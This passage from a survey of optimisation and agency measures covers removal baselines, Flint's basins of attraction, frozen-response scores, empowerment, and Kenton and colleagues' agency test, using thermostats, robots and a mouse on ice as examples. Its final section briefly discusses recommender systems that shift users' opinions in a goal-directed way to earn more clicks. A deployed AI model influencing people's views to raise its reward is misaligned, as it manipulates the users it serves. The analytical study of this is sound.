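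Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) set a stricter condition, under which an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out the required steps with its own observations and resources. This would remove impossible options, such as lifting a vase with a jammed gripper, from a random baseline, but it would not determine which of the remaining options to use.

### Finding an optimiser by changing cells

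So far, someone has had to specify where the agent is. In draft notes, Altair proposes a way to find it in Conway's Game of Life, where we can change any cell and rerun the world. We start with a grid that strongly optimises something, change some cells, and see how much the optimisation falls. If it falls sharply, the optimiser is in those cells. This test requires states to have a notion of place. Dovetail's *Optimization* sets the same condition for attributing a system's optimisation to an optimiser.

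Altair's example is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. The ordering ranks grids by how many gliders they contain. We switch each cell in turn from dead to alive or from alive to dead, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. Altair had not run this test but expected that most changes would either have no effect or leave almost no gliders.

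A change outside the gun can also destroy it. A new glider added in an empty part of the grid may fly into the gun and wreck it. Altair would not count those empty cells as part of the optimiser, although the gun depends on nothing dangerous starting there. Altair hoped that changing one cell at a time would avoid most such cases. The rules of the game support this, because a single live cell in empty space dies at the next step, and a glider needs five live cells. Changing many cells at random could create a moving pattern, but it would seldom be large enough and on course to destroy the gun, and a powerful optimiser might defend itself.

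However, changing one cell at a time can miss an optimiser that has a backup, such as either of the two watering robots. We would have to break both together, but even a grid of 100 by 100 cells has about 50 million pairs to test. Altair suggests something like a binary search, which would change large regions first and then narrow them down.

The test can also pick out things that an optimiser merely needs. Cutting the tidying robot's power cable stops the tidying as surely as damaging its program does, but few people would say that the cable does the optimising. This may not matter much if we use a removal baseline to measure what the whole installation achieves, but to measure what the program achieves, we must keep the cable in place.

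Once we have found the cells, we can easily remove them in the Game of Life by setting them all to dead. The usual rules still apply, although the new grid may be one that no earlier grid could have produced. A real room has no equivalent of a dead cell. Deleting a robot's atoms would leave a vacuum, and air would rush in, so we also have to decide what to put in the robot's place.

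## Measures that do not remove the optimiser

Several measures leave the robot in place, which avoids having to decide what would replace it. They do this partly because of a doubt about default probabilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that the more we know about how an agent works, the less its results surprise us. Programmers who write an optimisation algorithm know where it will end up, so by this reasoning it is not an optimiser to them, and someone who knew everything would find no optimisers at all.

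The usual reply is that Yudkowsky's measure calculates surprise as if no optimiser were present, so knowing how the tidying robot works does not change the chance that an untended room ends up tidy. If the builder lowers their estimate of that chance from 1/2048 to 1/4096, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12.

Another reply is to replace beliefs with an experiment that runs the same messy room with and without the robot. But if the world is deterministic and the room starts in exactly the same state each time, every run without the robot will end the same way. The default chance will be 0 or 1, so the score will be infinite or zero. An all-knowing observer would also get only these two scores, so complete knowledge rules out the scores in between but doesn't rule out optimisers.

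To get 11 bits, the experimenter has to vary something between runs, such as the mess or the visitors, and how they vary it determines the default distribution. This supports the reply that finding the default is "the entire problem, basically".

The same discussion includes an objection about two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits because the measure depends on where the world ends up, not on how hard it was to get there. A measure of how a system responds to its surroundings might treat the two presses alike.

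In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C tries to take the observer's beliefs out of the calculation. The main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules to one side of a room by opening and closing a door. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the demon must record where each molecule started, so how much more it can sort depends on how much free memory it has.

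Suppose the demon has used 600 of its 1,000 bits. It has 400 left, whatever an observer believes about the contents. But if a 100-bit program could reproduce those 600 bits, the demon could store the program instead and free another 500. The length of the shortest such program is called the Kolmogorov complexity of the memory. It depends somewhat on the programming language, but not on what anyone believes. However, it measures what the demon could still do, not what the gas would have done without the demon.

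### Recovering from a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint avoids the default distribution by asking whether a whole system still reaches its target states after a disturbance. An optimising system reaches these target states from a larger set of states, which Flint calls its basin of attraction.

One example of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the guess still ends at 1.414. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because shifting one ball changes where they come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push moves it to a new one.

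Flint's basin for the program is too large because it includes every number the computer can store. With the step size in Flint's code, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 30 makes the program overshoot further at every step. So whether the program recovers depends on which disturbances we try.

The choice of disturbances also affects how much an optimiser seems to contribute. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself. Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball there, and judges the system more robust with the robot, since it can lift the ball over a barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses, because a tiny change to its code could make it carry the ball to the top. The table shows two invented sets of tests.

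| Disturbances | Ball reaches the bottom without the robot | Ball reaches the bottom with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pushes and 50 barriers | 50 times | 100 times |
| 50 pushes and 50 code changes that reverse the robot's goal | 100 times | 50 times |

The robot makes the system more robust in the first row and less robust in the second, where the code changes have no effect without a robot. Both rows also compare a valley with a robot to one without, so measuring what the robot contributes still requires the removal baseline.

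Flint prefers not to ask that question. A tree can grow a new trunk after being cut down, but Flint sees no way to divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint compares asking whether Filan's liver is an optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This is a reasonable way to classify systems, but it doesn't help an owner decide whether a robot is worth keeping.

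Flint's definition works for some processes without an output channel. If a crew puts out one stretch of a forest fire's front and the fire spreads back into it, the forest is still heading for the same burnt state. Nobody has to define "no fire" to see this. But the definition may be too broad. One reader suggested that a large black hole might turn its galaxy into a system that optimises for an even larger black hole. The same reader pointed out that the definition may also be too narrow, since an agent that wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever its speed, and so has no set of target states.

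### Freezing the response

In 2022, a LessWrong contributor tried to measure optimisation without using a null action or the optimiser's absence as the baseline. Their first attempt compared a thermostat that responds to the room with one whose settings are unrelated to the temperature.

Suppose the room is equally likely to be hot, warm or cold. The first thermostat is off when the room is hot, on low when it is warm and on high when it is cold, so one step later the room is always warm. If we keep the same mix of settings but pair them with temperatures at random, the room stays equally likely to be hot, warm or cold. The contributor also counted the uncertainty about the thermostat's next setting, which brought the total to 1.6 bits in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The thermostat's score was the difference, 1.1 bits. This is a form of the random baseline, and it still requires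 probabilities.

A later version needs only one actual history and a tiny change to it. The model has two equations:

R(t) = R(t−1) − k × T(t−1)

T(t) = R(t−1) − 25

R is the room's temperature, T is the thermostat's reading of how far the room is above 25 degrees, and k is the strength of its heating and cooling. If the room starts at 35 degrees and k is 0.01, it gradually cools to 25. To calculate the score, we run the model three times:

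1. We leave everything as it was.
2. We start the room slightly warmer and let the thermostat respond.
3. We start the room warmer by the same amount, but make the thermostat repeat its outputs from the first run.

We then measure the gap between the room's temperature in the first run and its temperature in each of the other two. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the third run's gap to the second's. The table gives the scores 100 steps after a change of 1 degree.

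| Device | Gap if it responds | Gap if its output is frozen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with k = 0.01 | 0.37 degrees | 1 degree | 1.45 bits |
| Thermostat with k = 0.02 | 0.13 degrees | 1 degree | 2.95 bits |
| Heater on a timer | 1 degree | 1 degree | 0 bits |

The stronger thermostat scores about twice as much. The heater on a timer scores zero, even if its owner set the timer well, because it would produce the same output anyway. Changes in the weather make no difference in this model, since they affect all three runs equally.

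This method still has a baseline, a thermostat that cannot detect the disturbance. This baseline is easier to define than an idle thermostat because its frozen outputs are the ones the thermostat actually produced. Someone still has to choose what counts as part of the thermostat, which variable to disturb and when to measure the result.

Freezing also handles some cases of shared work better than removal did with the two watering robots. If two thermostats with k = 0.01 control the same room, freezing either one gives a score of about 1.5 bits, and freezing both gives 2.95 bits. The two individual scores add up to nearly the joint score because both thermostats respond all the time, whereas the old watering robot acted only when the new one failed.

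However, the response to a small disturbance can be a poor guide to total impact. A more realistic heater has limited power, so when the room is far too cold, it runs at full power whether or not the room is a fraction of a degree warmer. Freezing its output then changes nothing, and the heater scores zero even though it is heating the room as much as it can.

To fix this, the contributor added up how much the heater reduces such differences over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. In the time allowed, the heater could change the room's temperature by 10 degrees, so rooms that started between 15 and 35 degrees ended near 25, and about 20 degrees of variation disappeared. The calculated total was 19.96, and halving the heater's power halved it. But the total depends on the range of starting temperatures, which has taken the place of the default distribution. A range from 20 to 30 would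 have given only about 10.

The contributor also tried the measure on the Lorenz system, a set of three linked equations that can behave chaotically. With settings that brought all three variables to rest, one variable had a negative score, meaning that its responses made a disturbance fade more slowly. So a system can settle into a stable state even when one of its parts slows the process. With chaotic settings, the scores fluctuated wildly.

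*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) counts a world as regulated if its output is simple, meaning that a short program can reproduce it. Its main result is that regulation in this sense forces algorithmic dependence between the world and the regulator. A room kept at a steady temperature by a thermostat has a simple temperature record, but so does a deep cellar with no thermostat. We can therefore use a simple record to judge what a thermostat achieved only if we also know what the temperature would have done without it.

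### What an agent could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed in 2005 to measure an agent's control over its future by what it could do. Imagine that someone at the controls of a heater wants to send a message to a friend who can see only the room's thermometer. Empowerment is the most information they could send per attempt, on average over many attempts:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(A; S)

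Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors show later, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information about A in S. If the heater has three settings that reliably make the room cold, warm or hot, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If someone opens a window and the room is cold at every setting, the heater's empowerment falls to zero.

The formula contains a baseline, which is clearest in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015). For each action, the formula compares what would follow that action with the average of what would follow each possible action. This average resembles the outcome of a random agent, except that its weights are chosen to make the result largest instead of being equal.

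One benefit of empowerment is that duplicate actions do not change it, though they distort a uniformly random baseline. If two of a heater's three settings leave the room cold and the third makes it hot, empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for a heater with one cold setting and one hot. Relabelling the actions does not change empowerment either.

These weights do not describe how the agent behaves. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure covers only potential effects, so the agent can calculate it without actually affecting the world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the link between a body and its environment, and notes that an actual control program may achieve less. The tidying robot therefore has the same empowerment whether its program makes it tidy the room or stand in the doorway.

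Empowerment also does not rank outcomes. If a demolition charge raises the number of distinguishable results an agent can produce from four to eight, the agent's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3, even if it never uses the charge. The measure is useful for judging how much damage an agent could do, but it does not estimate how much the agent has done.

The measure counts only effects that the agent can sense. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the options "available and visible to the organism". If a robot has no microphone, its ability to wake the neighbours adds nothing to its score. The user must also choose how far ahead to look, because a heater that cannot change the temperature within a minute may have full control of it within an hour.

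Recent work has extended empowerment to several agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent formula does not carry over directly to agents that interact. When two people share a heater, for instance, whether one of them can warm the room depends on what the other is doing to the controls.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment while a robot follows a given policy. The person can react to what they see rather than fixing all their actions in advance. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, empowerment is at most 10 × log₂ 4, or 20 bits.

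If a robot locks most of the doors in a building, this number should fall for the people inside. It could measure one kind of impact, but only by comparing the robot's policy with another one. If a person would have 12 bits with an idle robot and has 9 with this one, the robot has reduced this by 3 bits. We would then need to define what counts as idle, which raises all the difficulties of defining the null action.

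### Whether behaviour depends on its effects

Kenton and colleagues contrast a business with a rock to illustrate their test of whether a system's policy adapts when its actions have different effects. A business that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to prices will set its prices differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

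The main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90% of the time and on its left 10% of the time. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these figures would swap. A mouse that had learnt about the change would then try to go left in order to end up on the right.

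A further test of what the mouse wants is to stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The comparison world in these tests contains the same agent, but the agent's actions have different effects, so nobody has to remove the agent or define a null action. However, someone has to choose which effects to change and give the agent a chance to learn about the changes. If the change comes as a surprise after the mouse has settled on a policy, the policy will stay the same and the test will fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

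An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will still turn the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. A system whose policy no longer changes after training is not an agent by this definition, but the training process is.

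The same thermostat passed the frozen-response test because its output changes with the temperature. The tests disagree because the frozen-response test looks for a change in output, while the other looks for a change in the rule that produces the output. Abel and colleagues use this kind of disagreement as evidence that agency depends on a chosen frame. We could count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or see the system as a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

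*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues' view would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. It instead divides information processing into three ordered classes and holds that agency arises only in the highest. The objection identifies a real drawback of their view but doesn't refute it. Even if agency is objective, we can know that something is an agent without knowing how much it has changed the world.

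Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, Kenton and colleagues' test concerns goals, not the size of an effect. It can distinguish deliberate from accidental influence, as in their example of a system that recommends online content. An earlier proposal would reward such a system for the clicks that a model of each user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that changing people's opinions would not increase its reward.

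Kenton and colleagues found that whether a recommender influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way depends on where its model of those users comes from. If the model learnt from the clicks of past users, it may already reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. The recommender's policy would then change if people responded differently to what it showed them, which is a sign of goal-directed influence. If the predictions come from a different procedure, the policy may not depend on how opinions shift. Neither result shows how large the effect is, since a recommender could change millions of people's opinions by accident or have almost no effect despite being goal-directed.
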